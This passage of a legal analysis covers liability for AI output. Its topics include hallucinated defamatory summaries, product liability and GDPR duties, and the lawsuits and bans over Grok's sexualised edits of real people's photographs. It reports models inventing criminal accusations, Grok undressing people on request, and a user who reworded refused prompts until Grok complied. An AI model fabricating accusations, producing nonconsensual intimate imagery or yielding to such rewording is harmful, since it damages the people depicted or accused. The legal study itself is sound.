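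Ashley MacIsaac's claim in Ontario also involves a specific loss. According to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he says he learned of the false summary when a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts, and he is seeking $1.5 million.

### Fault and harm outside the United States

English defamation law does not normally require a claimant to prove that a publisher was careless, but it does require serious harm to reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a claimant like Walters would struggle to prove serious harm, because only one person read the statement and he did not believe it. She regards the identity of the publisher as one of the hardest open questions. She also doubts that courts can keep assuming that users distrust chatbots as people come to rely on them at work.

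In Germany, an injunction requires no proof of fault. LG München I put the burden of supporting the damaging factual claims on Google, and citing anonymous customer reviews did not meet it. Where the overviews expressed opinions, the judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm, rather than anyone at Google, had produced them. An injunction is therefore the most accessible remedy for someone in Germany who is falsely accused in a model's output, but it does not compensate for a lost job or contract.

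### Deciding the report request

The person accused in the report request is presumably a private individual, so negligence is enough in the United States. The outcome then depends largely on what happened after the summary arrived.

If the clerk compares the summary with the papers, notices the error and deletes it, the claim fails for much the same reasons as Walters's. But if the clerk believes the summary and the insurer cancels the person's policy, the error has caused a measurable loss even though only one person read it. An American court might also presume some of the damage, because a confidential summary of an insurance file is similar to the credit report in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). In that case, a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The US Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without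 proof of actual malice because the report did not concern a public matter.

Fault is harder to prove, and the claimant will probably need an expert to explain what a careful provider does. The upload helps the claimant here. ChatGPT could not open the document that Riehl linked to, but in the report request the provider's system had the papers, so software could check whether a conviction mentioned in the summary appears anywhere in them. The provider will reply that no such check catches every error and that its customer had the papers too. Both arguments are reasonable, so the claim could well reach a jury. Internal tests showing that the model often invented convictions would help the claimant, as would an earlier complaint about the same error.

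A general warning that AI makes mistakes should protect the provider less than it protected OpenAI, because Riehl had particular reasons to distrust the answer, while a clerk has some reason to trust a tool the insurer bought to summarise files.

The developer is a less promising defendant if another company runs the model. The developer may have trained the model carelessly, but it did not send the summary to anyone. The insurer supplied the tool, but some American courts do not treat communication within a company as publication. The accused person may do better to challenge the cancellation of the policy, or to use data protection law where it applies.

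If the clerk forwards the summary to another insurer, the clerk repeats the accusation, and someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it. It is no defence that an AI wrote the statement, and Section 230 is a weak defence for someone who asked for the summary. The clerk had the papers and could have checked the accusation in minutes, so negligence is much easier to prove against the clerk than against the provider. The clerk's employer may be liable as well.

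The clerk's best defence is privilege. English and American law protect some honest communications between people with a shared interest, such as a warning about suspected fraud, but a sender who knows the accusation is false loses that protection.

A provider may still be liable after a user forwards its output. An original publisher can be liable for repetition it should have expected, and people commonly write workplace summaries to pass them on. In 2023, OpenAI told users in its terms to verify the output and take responsibility for anything they published. Such terms can shift the cost from the provider to the user, but they do not bind the accused person, who never agreed to them.

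Anyone affected by such a summary should save the exact text, find out who has read it, and write to the provider identifying each false statement. The letter should ask for a correction, because Walters lost his claim for punitive damages by not requesting one. It also informs the company of the false statements, and the claimant may later need to prove that the company knew about them. Evidence of a lost contract or job is more useful to a claim than an estimate of how many people might have seen the output.

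### Negligence and the UK statement

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. Courts are wary of allowing negligence claims for purely financial or reputational losses, partly because defamation law has its own limits and defences. So negligence is more useful to someone who has suffered physical injury or psychiatric illness than to the person described in the report request.

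The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in 2026. It does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks existing law can be gradually extended to deal with these harms. An AI tool is not a legal person, so nobody is vicariously liable for it as they would be for an employee. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to check its output, and conceivably if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

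Causation is the most relevant part for the photograph request. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. A company that sells a general image editor with working safeguards can rely on this view, but that is much harder for a company that knows its tool routinely undresses people in uploaded photographs.

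For false statements, the taskforce looks at how a company presents its chatbot. A business that puts a chatbot on its website probably adopts the chatbot's statements to customers as its own, whereas someone who passes on text labelled as AI output, with no knowledge of the subject, probably does not vouch for its accuracy. This part of the law protects people who rely on a false statement, so it does little for the person whom the summary accused. It might help an insurer that lost money because of a bad summary, though the insurer's contract with the provider would usually decide the matter.

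The taskforce suggests that a company may be a publisher in defamation law if a person reviewed the output or if the company used AI to publish statements publicly in the course of business. A private summary that nobody at the provider reviewed fits neither description well. An English court might still hold the provider responsible for text its own system composed, but the taskforce's statement offers limited support for such a claim.

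### When a chatbot is a defective product

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries without proof that it was careless. Courts in the United States have applied it to physical goods and not to ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product.

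In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional personalities. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. She was also unwilling at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

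The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may find the ruling's reasoning persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, sued it in California that August, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the boy misused the service. Julia Smakman, writing for the think tank CEPA, listed *Raine v. OpenAI* among the cases still awaiting judgment. She thinks a recent verdict against Meta and YouTube over the addictive design of their platforms helps claimants who challenge a chatbot's design, but she expects them to have trouble proving both that the company fell below a reasonable standard and that this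 caused the harm.

Under the distinction in *Garcia*, a workable test for uploads is whether the complaint would still make sense without quoting the output. A complaint that a tool lets anyone sexualise a photograph of a real person meets this test because it is about the tool's design. *Asato v. xAI* concerns altered photographs of that kind. If the complaint is instead "The summary said I was convicted of fraud", it is about a statement, and a court is likely to treat it as a matter for defamation law. A lawyer could recast it as a complaint about a summariser with no fact-checking, but the only injury would still be to the claimant's reputation.

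### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A model released in the summer of 2026 therefore falls under the old rules, unless a later update changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

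Under the new directive, software is a product however the company supplies it. The preamble expressly includes software that people use over a network or through the cloud, so a hosted model is a product. It also lists AI developers as manufacturers. A business that sells an application under its own brand is a manufacturer too, even if the application runs on another company's model. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was the defective component. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

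A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence where the defect results from software, updates or a lack of safety updates, if these are within the manufacturer's control. This matters for hosted models because the provider can change the filters and the model at any time.

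The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.
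- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Smakman thinks claimants will still struggle, because nobody has yet established how safe a chatbot should be.

Most disputes about AI output fall outside the directive because it covers only certain losses. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data, provided the data are not used professionally at all. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim on their own. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book or a media file.

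Under the directive, the person in the report request cannot claim for a damaged reputation or a lost contract, and the publisher in the novel request cannot claim for lost sales. The colleague in the photograph request could claim only for a recognised psychological illness, and would have to show both that the picture was cruel and that the tool was defective. Contract terms cannot exclude liability under the directive.

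The United Kingdom has not adopted the new rules. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies to tangible goods, as CEPA notes, so it is unlikely to help someone harmed by a hosted model.

### Controller or processor

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives affected people in the EU rights that do not depend on injury or publication. They can enforce these rights mainly against the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions, has narrower duties.

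A provider can be a controller for one use of a model and a processor for another. With a consumer chatbot, the provider normally decides how long to keep conversations, whether to train on them and how to check them for abuse, which makes it a controller. With a business interface, the customer usually decides what to upload and why, so the customer is the controller and the provider is its processor, under a contract the GDPR requires.

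A provider can be both a processor and a controller. If it uses a business customer's files to train its own models, it decides the purpose itself and becomes a controller for that use. Monitoring for abuse is less clear, because the provider may do it partly to protect its own service. The label in the contract is evidence of each company's role, but the decisions each company actually makes count for more.

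When the insurer's clerk makes the report request through Bedrock, the insurer is the controller for the summary and AWS is ordinarily its processor. The clerk acts for the insurer, so is not a separate controller. If the clerk instead pasted the same papers into a personal chatbot account without permission, the chatbot's provider would probably be a controller, and the clerk might become one too.

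The GDPR does not apply to individuals' purely personal or household activities. Someone who uploads a relative's letter for help in understanding it can rely on this exemption. The exemption does not cover publication to an unlimited audience, as the EU Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish woman who had described her fellow church volunteers on a website. A user who alters a photograph of someone and posts it online therefore loses the exemption. A user who keeps it private has a better argument for the exemption, though other laws may still prohibit making the altered photograph.

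The household exemption covers the user, not the provider. The preamble to the GDPR states that the law still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The colleague may therefore have a GDPR claim against the provider but none against a user who kept the picture private. *Russmedia* established that a controller cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

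A false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data without delay. Affected people can demand correction and, in some cases, erasure, for example if the processing was unlawful. An accusation of a criminal offence raises a further problem, because the GDPR restricts the use of data about convictions.

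In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen would have had difficulty suing for defamation if nobody else had seen the answer, but he could make a data protection complaint either way.

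Disclaimers also protect a company less under the GDPR than they did in *Walters*. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable output is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. The authorities did not demand perfect output, however, and the GDPR refers to reasonable steps, so a provider that tests its model and acts on complaints could still comply.

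Correcting a model is technically difficult because its parameters contain no separate, editable entry for each person. In an earlier dispute with noyb, OpenAI said it could block certain output about a person but could not correct the underlying information. Blocking may also hide accurate statements, and the false claim may return in different words.

The error in the report request is easier to correct. If the model made up the conviction while summarising the papers, there may be nothing about the person to remove from the model. The insurer can delete the summary from its files, and AWS can delete any copy it keeps as processor. If the insurer has disclosed the false accusation to others, it must also tell each of them about the correction or deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

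In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a claimant seeking compensation under the GDPR must prove actual damage as well as a breach, though distress can qualify and need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. A controller escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. For the person accused in the report request, the insurer is therefore usually the better defendant under the GDPR, even though the provider's system generated the sentence.

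## Altered photographs: the lawsuits over Grok and the bans on nudification

Data protection and product liability laws give the colleague in the photograph request some rights, but their drafters did not have fake nudes in mind. In 2026, courts and legislatures began to deal with such pictures directly, mostly because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, altered an enormous number of photographs of real people around the turn of the year.

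Those events included every role from the photograph request. Users chose the photographs and wrote the instructions, xAI's servers generated the new pictures, and Grok's account on X posted many of them.

### The image-editing feature on X

xAI launched the feature on December 29, 2025. As PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) explains, X users could edit any picture they came across on the platform, whoever had posted it. They could also tag Grok's account and describe the change they wanted, and the account published the result as a reply. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), people now suing the company say that users quickly began giving instructions such as "Remove her clothes".

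These users did not have to upload anything. Often the affected person had posted the photograph, and a stranger supplied only a one-sentence prompt. That weakens the argument that a provider merely processes what its users supply.

xAI changed the feature in stages. On January 4 it added filters against sexual content involving minors, and a few days later it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok's account from putting real people into revealing clothing. Two days later The Guardian reported that it could still make videos that stripped real women to bikinis, and could publish them on X. xAI says it tightened the safeguards again on January 20.

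X held users responsible. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) reports X's statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is a fair warning to users, but it doesn't settle whether X is also responsible. xAI's servers made these pictures, whereas an uploaded picture already exists when the platform receives it.

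### How many images

The best-known figures on Grok's sexualised images come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised and found 101 that probably showed children in a sexualised way. The resulting estimates are about 3 million and 23,000 images, respectively.

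The second estimate is based on those 101 pictures. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would widen the range. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. It is therefore unknown what share of the 3 million sexualised pictures were unlawful.

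Other counts used different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess age, and found that 2 percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Even the lowest of these counts makes it hard to argue that the misuse was rare or that nobody could have foreseen it continuing.

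### The claims against xAI

A woman from South Carolina filed the first class action in a federal court in California on January 23. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises her complaint. It says she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The picture stayed up for three days, and more than a hundred people viewed it. She says X refused to remove it. Her eleven claims include product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation.

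The complaint alleges that xAI left out safeguards that are standard in the industry. It also relies on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. In the prompt, which xAI had published, the company told Grok that, outside certain listed policies, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". This wording is evidence that xAI itself contributed to the output. xAI can reply that much adult content is lawful and that permitting it is different from telling a model to undress real people.

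Three more plaintiffs have joined the case. One alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so her claim depends only on Grok having generated them. Of these claims, hers is the closest to a case in which a user asks for an altered photograph and keeps the result.

The public rulings in this case are procedural. The judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*), and in September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In New York, a woman with a similar complaint failed to delay the transfer of her case to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). The location of a case may affect its outcome, but none of these rulings concerns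 who is responsible for the pictures.

One of two other proposed class actions in California, begun in March, concerns people whose childhood photographs Grok allegedly turned into abuse material. *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), from the claimants' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, mentions an allegation that xAI also profited by licensing its technology to other companies' apps. If that is right, xAI would have to answer in some cases as a developer that supplied the technology while another company dealt with the user. The claimants have since added the developer Stability AI as a defendant. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes the other case, in which a survivor alleges that xAI uses abusive outputs to train Grok further. Users don't ask for that training, so xAI could hardly hold them responsible for it.

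Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had publicly criticised Musk and Grok, sued xAI in June after Grok users made sexualised images of her. Slaughter and May (2026) believes hers is the first claim of its kind in the English High Court. She relies on data protection law and on misuse of private information, a privacy claim that does not require a false statement. She also cites Grok's system prompt and argues that xAI is responsible for how it designed Grok. According to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, she wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making such images of her. xAI had filed no defence by late July, and no court had tested her allegations.

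Public authorities have mainly challenged what the company told consumers. Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon followed on November 23, 2026, with the first suits by US states over these images (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The states are suing SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February, and allege that it misled people about Grok's safety and promoted a "spicy mode" without proper safeguards. The deception claim avoids the dispute over who made the pictures because it concerns the company's own statements about safety.

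### The Amsterdam injunction

A Dutch court has gone further than any of these, though only in a preliminary ruling. Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order against xAI and X. The companies' lawyers had written on March 6 that Grok could not generate non-consensual intimate images of real people. On March 9, Offlimits used it to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, and Grok did not check whether that person had consented.

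The Amsterdam District Court ruled against the companies on March 26. It concluded that both companies must prevent unlawful outputs even though users write the prompts, according to Golunova (2026) in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. The companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked.

The court applied the GDPR to pictures that undress real people. xAI's privacy policy named the company as controller for users in the Netherlands, so the unlawful use of someone's face was xAI's own breach, which resembles direct liability. For child sexual abuse material, the court applied Dutch tort law and held that facilitating it is unlawful, which is closer to secondary liability.

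xAI may not generate or distribute images that undress Dutch residents, wholly or partly, without their explicit consent. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks that rule. Each defendant faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. PPC Land notes the judge's remark that the companies would pay nothing if their safeguards worked as they claimed. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the order the first of its kind in Europe. It followed a summary hearing, awarded no damages and did not finally decide liability.

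### xAI's claim against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in a federal court in Texas. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that this is apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false names and kept rewording requests that Grok had refused until Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual ones. The company is seeking damages and a permanent ban for breach of its terms of service. Harwood faces separate criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the suit when it was reported.

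In a contract claim, the court decides only what the user owes the company. Even if xAI won, it could still have owed the people in the photographs better protection, because the user and the provider can both be responsible for the same picture.

xAI also has to show that there was a contract. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, an unrelated privacy case, a federal judge in California held in August that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given the plaintiff conspicuous enough notice of the terms (PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026)). The Texas court does not have to follow that ruling, and Harwood may have seen different screens. But a provider that plans to blame users for breaking its rules should keep proof that they accepted them.

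The complaint may also help xAI's opponents. xAI says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. These figures show real enforcement, but also that xAI knew people were persistently trying to misuse Grok. Claimants will cite them as proof that the harm was foreseeable.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

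In May 2026, Minnesota enacted the first American ban on tools that "nudify" photographs, by 197 votes to 1. Three women testified that a man they all knew and trusted had made sexual images of them. One said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook page and targeted more than 80 other women.

The ban applies to those who supply the technology, such as website operators and software developers. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an image falls within it if three things are true:

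- The person in it is identifiable.
- It shows an intimate part that the original did not show.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law does not apply to tools such as Photoshop when a human creator applies substantial technical or artistic skill. It has no exception for consent, and xAI complains that it does not require proof that the supplier knew about the image.

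The penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. TechSpot (2026) reports xAI's calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it violates the First Amendment. The US Justice Department backed the company, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. In Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the state quotes his reasoning that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold while the case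 continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). It has not struck the law down.

The constitutional dispute is over whether Minnesota's ban is too broad. The state took its definition of an intimate part from its law on sexual offences, where the term includes the breast, the buttocks and the inner thigh. xAI argues that the ban could therefore apply to images of swimwear and shirtless men, and to political satire such as a picture it made of two governors as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though largely unsympathetic to the company, agrees that the legislature drafted the law too broadly.

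The state answers that satirical pictures are not realistic enough to fall within the definition, and that people can still make them by other means. The definition probably does exclude the sumo wrestlers, but a convincing picture of a shirtless politician is harder to exclude. In its brief, the state accepts that the ban covers a photograph altered to put a fully clothed person in a Speedo. On consent, it says that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one. That may be true, but by saying so the state concedes that the law stops some harmless uses.

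Both sides have taken positions on authorship that could hurt them elsewhere. To avoid the strictest constitutional test, Minnesota argues that Grok is a tool and that its users create the images. Any AI company seeking Section 230 protection could cite that argument. xAI also describes the pictures as ones "that users create", while claiming free-speech protection for the product that makes them.

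### The European Union's ban

On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The ban became part of the EU's AI Act and has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was too late to cover the pictures Grok made in January.

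Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. Article 5(1)(ba) requires an identifiable person's explicit consent to the particular generation or alteration of realistic images, video or audio of their intimate parts, or of them in sexually explicit activity. An edit does not count as manipulation under (ba) if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity, so a user may brighten an existing nude photograph. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material.

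For a company that puts such a system on the market, the test runs as follows:

1. Is making this material the system's intended purpose? If so, the Act prohibits the system.
2. If not, is it a reasonably foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes to the system? If it isn't, the ban does not apply.
3. If it is, does the system have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the result and correct misuse that the company observes or hears about? If it doesn't, the Act prohibits the system.

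An app advertised for undressing people fails at the first step. General image editors will usually reach the third step, because most can alter a photograph of a person. In that step's wording, "reasonable and adequate" suggests that some failures are tolerable, but "reliably prevent" suggests that there cannot be many. A company is in a much better position if it can show how often its filters fail and what it did after each report.

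The ban on using such a system applies only to a deployer that uses it for this purpose. Someone acting in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer, so the Act does not cover most people who make such pictures. National criminal law may cover them. Dutch law, for example, already prohibits both making and distributing fake nudes without consent.

### Laws aimed at the user

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people online without their consent, including AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For images of adults, the publisher must have intended harm or the publication must have caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

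Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. Returning an image privately to one user is not publication of the kind the Act targets, and a chatbot without a public feed may not be a covered platform.

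Grok's public replies are a harder case because the user asked for the picture but xAI's account posted it. A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody published it knowingly, which is easier against the user who gave the command than against a company whose software carried it out. The duty to remove images avoids this difficulty because it begins with a removal request. The US Senate has also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue under federal law.

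British law applies at an earlier stage. According to Slaughter and May, a user commits an offence by creating, or even requesting, a non-consensual intimate deepfake of an adult. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds an offence for companies and their officers who make or supply a tool for generating such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. This offence also covers suppliers abroad.

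### If no safeguard is complete

AI companies can object that every filter sometimes fails. xAI says that Minnesota's law punishes even a provider that forbids nudification and enforces its rules. If a filter stopped 99 percent of attempts at 3 million images, it would still let 30,000 through, and the maximum penalties under Minnesota's law would total $15 billion. A company facing that risk might stop editing photographs of people altogether, which would prevent the abuse but also stop users from restoring family pictures.

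The best reply is that undressing a stranger in a photo at the first plain request is a different kind of failure from giving way to a determined user after many refusals. The California plaintiffs describe the first kind, while xAI's complaint against Harwood describes the second. The difference can matter under the EU's test but not, as xAI reads it, under Minnesota's, although a court could consider it when setting a penalty if the law allows.

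Minnesota adds that xAI can switch off the relevant editing function without withdrawing the whole product. It also argues that removing images afterwards is a poor substitute, because somebody must first find them and more than half of victims do not know who made them. These are good reasons to place duties on the provider, but less persuasive reasons to ignore how careful it has been.

Proving that a safeguard works is difficult. xAI told the Amsterdam court that it had not tested prompts involving minors because such tests would be illegal. The court thought this undercut the company's flat assurance that Grok could not produce such material. A provider in that position would do better to describe what it has tested and the results than to promise that the output is impossible.

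### Deciding the photograph request

Suppose the user gets a realistic nude picture of the colleague from a general image editor.

| Law | The user | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban, if it comes back into force | Not its target | Liable, whatever it knew and whether or not anyone publishes the picture |
| EU AI Act | Outside the Act when acting privately | In breach if ordinary users can get such pictures and its safeguards are inadequate |
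| Take It Down Act | Commits a crime by publishing the picture if the other conditions are met | Probably not liable for returning it privately; a platform that hosts it must remove it on request |
| UK criminal law | Commits an offence by asking | Commits one if it supplied the tool for this use |
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Exempt if the use is purely personal | Responsible as controller for its use of the colleague's face |

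The user is the clearest wrongdoer, but the provider may also be liable. That depends mostly on how easily the tool complied with the request, so the colleague's lawyer should try to obtain the whole exchange, not only the final picture. If the user had asked only for a new background and the model had removed the colleague's clothes, the provider could not blame the request.

Most of these laws use narrower terms than "sexualised". If the picture shows the colleague in a bikini, the Take It Down Act does not apply and the EU ban probably does not either, because the picture shows neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. Minnesota's definition may cover it, and so may the Amsterdam order, which extends to partial undressing. Many of the images in CCDH's count may also fall outside the Take It Down Act and the EU ban.

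A business that sells an image editor under its own name is a provider under the AI Act even if it rents the model from another company, so it cannot avoid the ban by blaming the model's developer. An employer whose employee uses a general office assistant to make the banned images is in a better position, because the employer did not use the system for that purpose.

To get compensation in the United States, the colleague will probably need a state-law claim, such as invasion of privacy or defective design. If the provider invokes Section 230, the parties will dispute whether its model contributed to what makes the picture unlawful when it drew the body. In the EU, the AI Act does not itself entitle the colleague to damages, but a breach of the ban could trigger the presumption that the product was defective and so support a product liability claim for psychological illness.

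## How AI statutes and contracts divide duties between developer, application and user

The EU's ban on nudification tools is part of the AI Act, which gives separate duties to the companies that build AI systems and the businesses that use them. Public authorities enforce those duties, while contracts between the companies decide who bears a loss when someone has to pay. The affected person usually has no part in either the enforcement or the contracts. A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe damages, and a contract that makes the user "solely responsible" does not stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider.

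### Roles under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a model from a system. A system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which the law firm CMS wrote with Microsoft's sponsorship, compares the model to an engine and the system to a car. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4o is the model and Microsoft Copilot is the system.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority for more than private purposes. According to the amended text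 that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is intended for use in the EU.

These roles depend much more on who develops and markets the system than on whose servers run it. Suppose the insurer in the report request built its summariser on Bedrock for its own staff. The insurer would be both the provider and the deployer under the AI Act, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, it would only be a deployer. Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model. AWS is harder to classify, because it runs the model but developed neither it nor the summariser. CMS counts Microsoft as the provider of the comparable Azure OpenAI Service, and warns that Microsoft's compliance does not excuse a customer that builds its own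 system on the service.

### When a customer takes over the provider's duties

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and life insurance, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under Article 25, another business takes over these duties if it does any of the following:

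- It puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

CMS uses recruitment to illustrate the change of purpose. If a recruiter uses Copilot to translate or summarise CVs but assesses the candidates personally, the employer is still only a deployer. If the recruiting team builds an agent that scores and ranks candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. Similarly, an insurer can summarise claim files without much difficulty but takes on far heavier duties if it reconfigures the summariser to assess and price life insurance applicants.

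The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the business that replaces it. Under the amendments of July 2026, this help means handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

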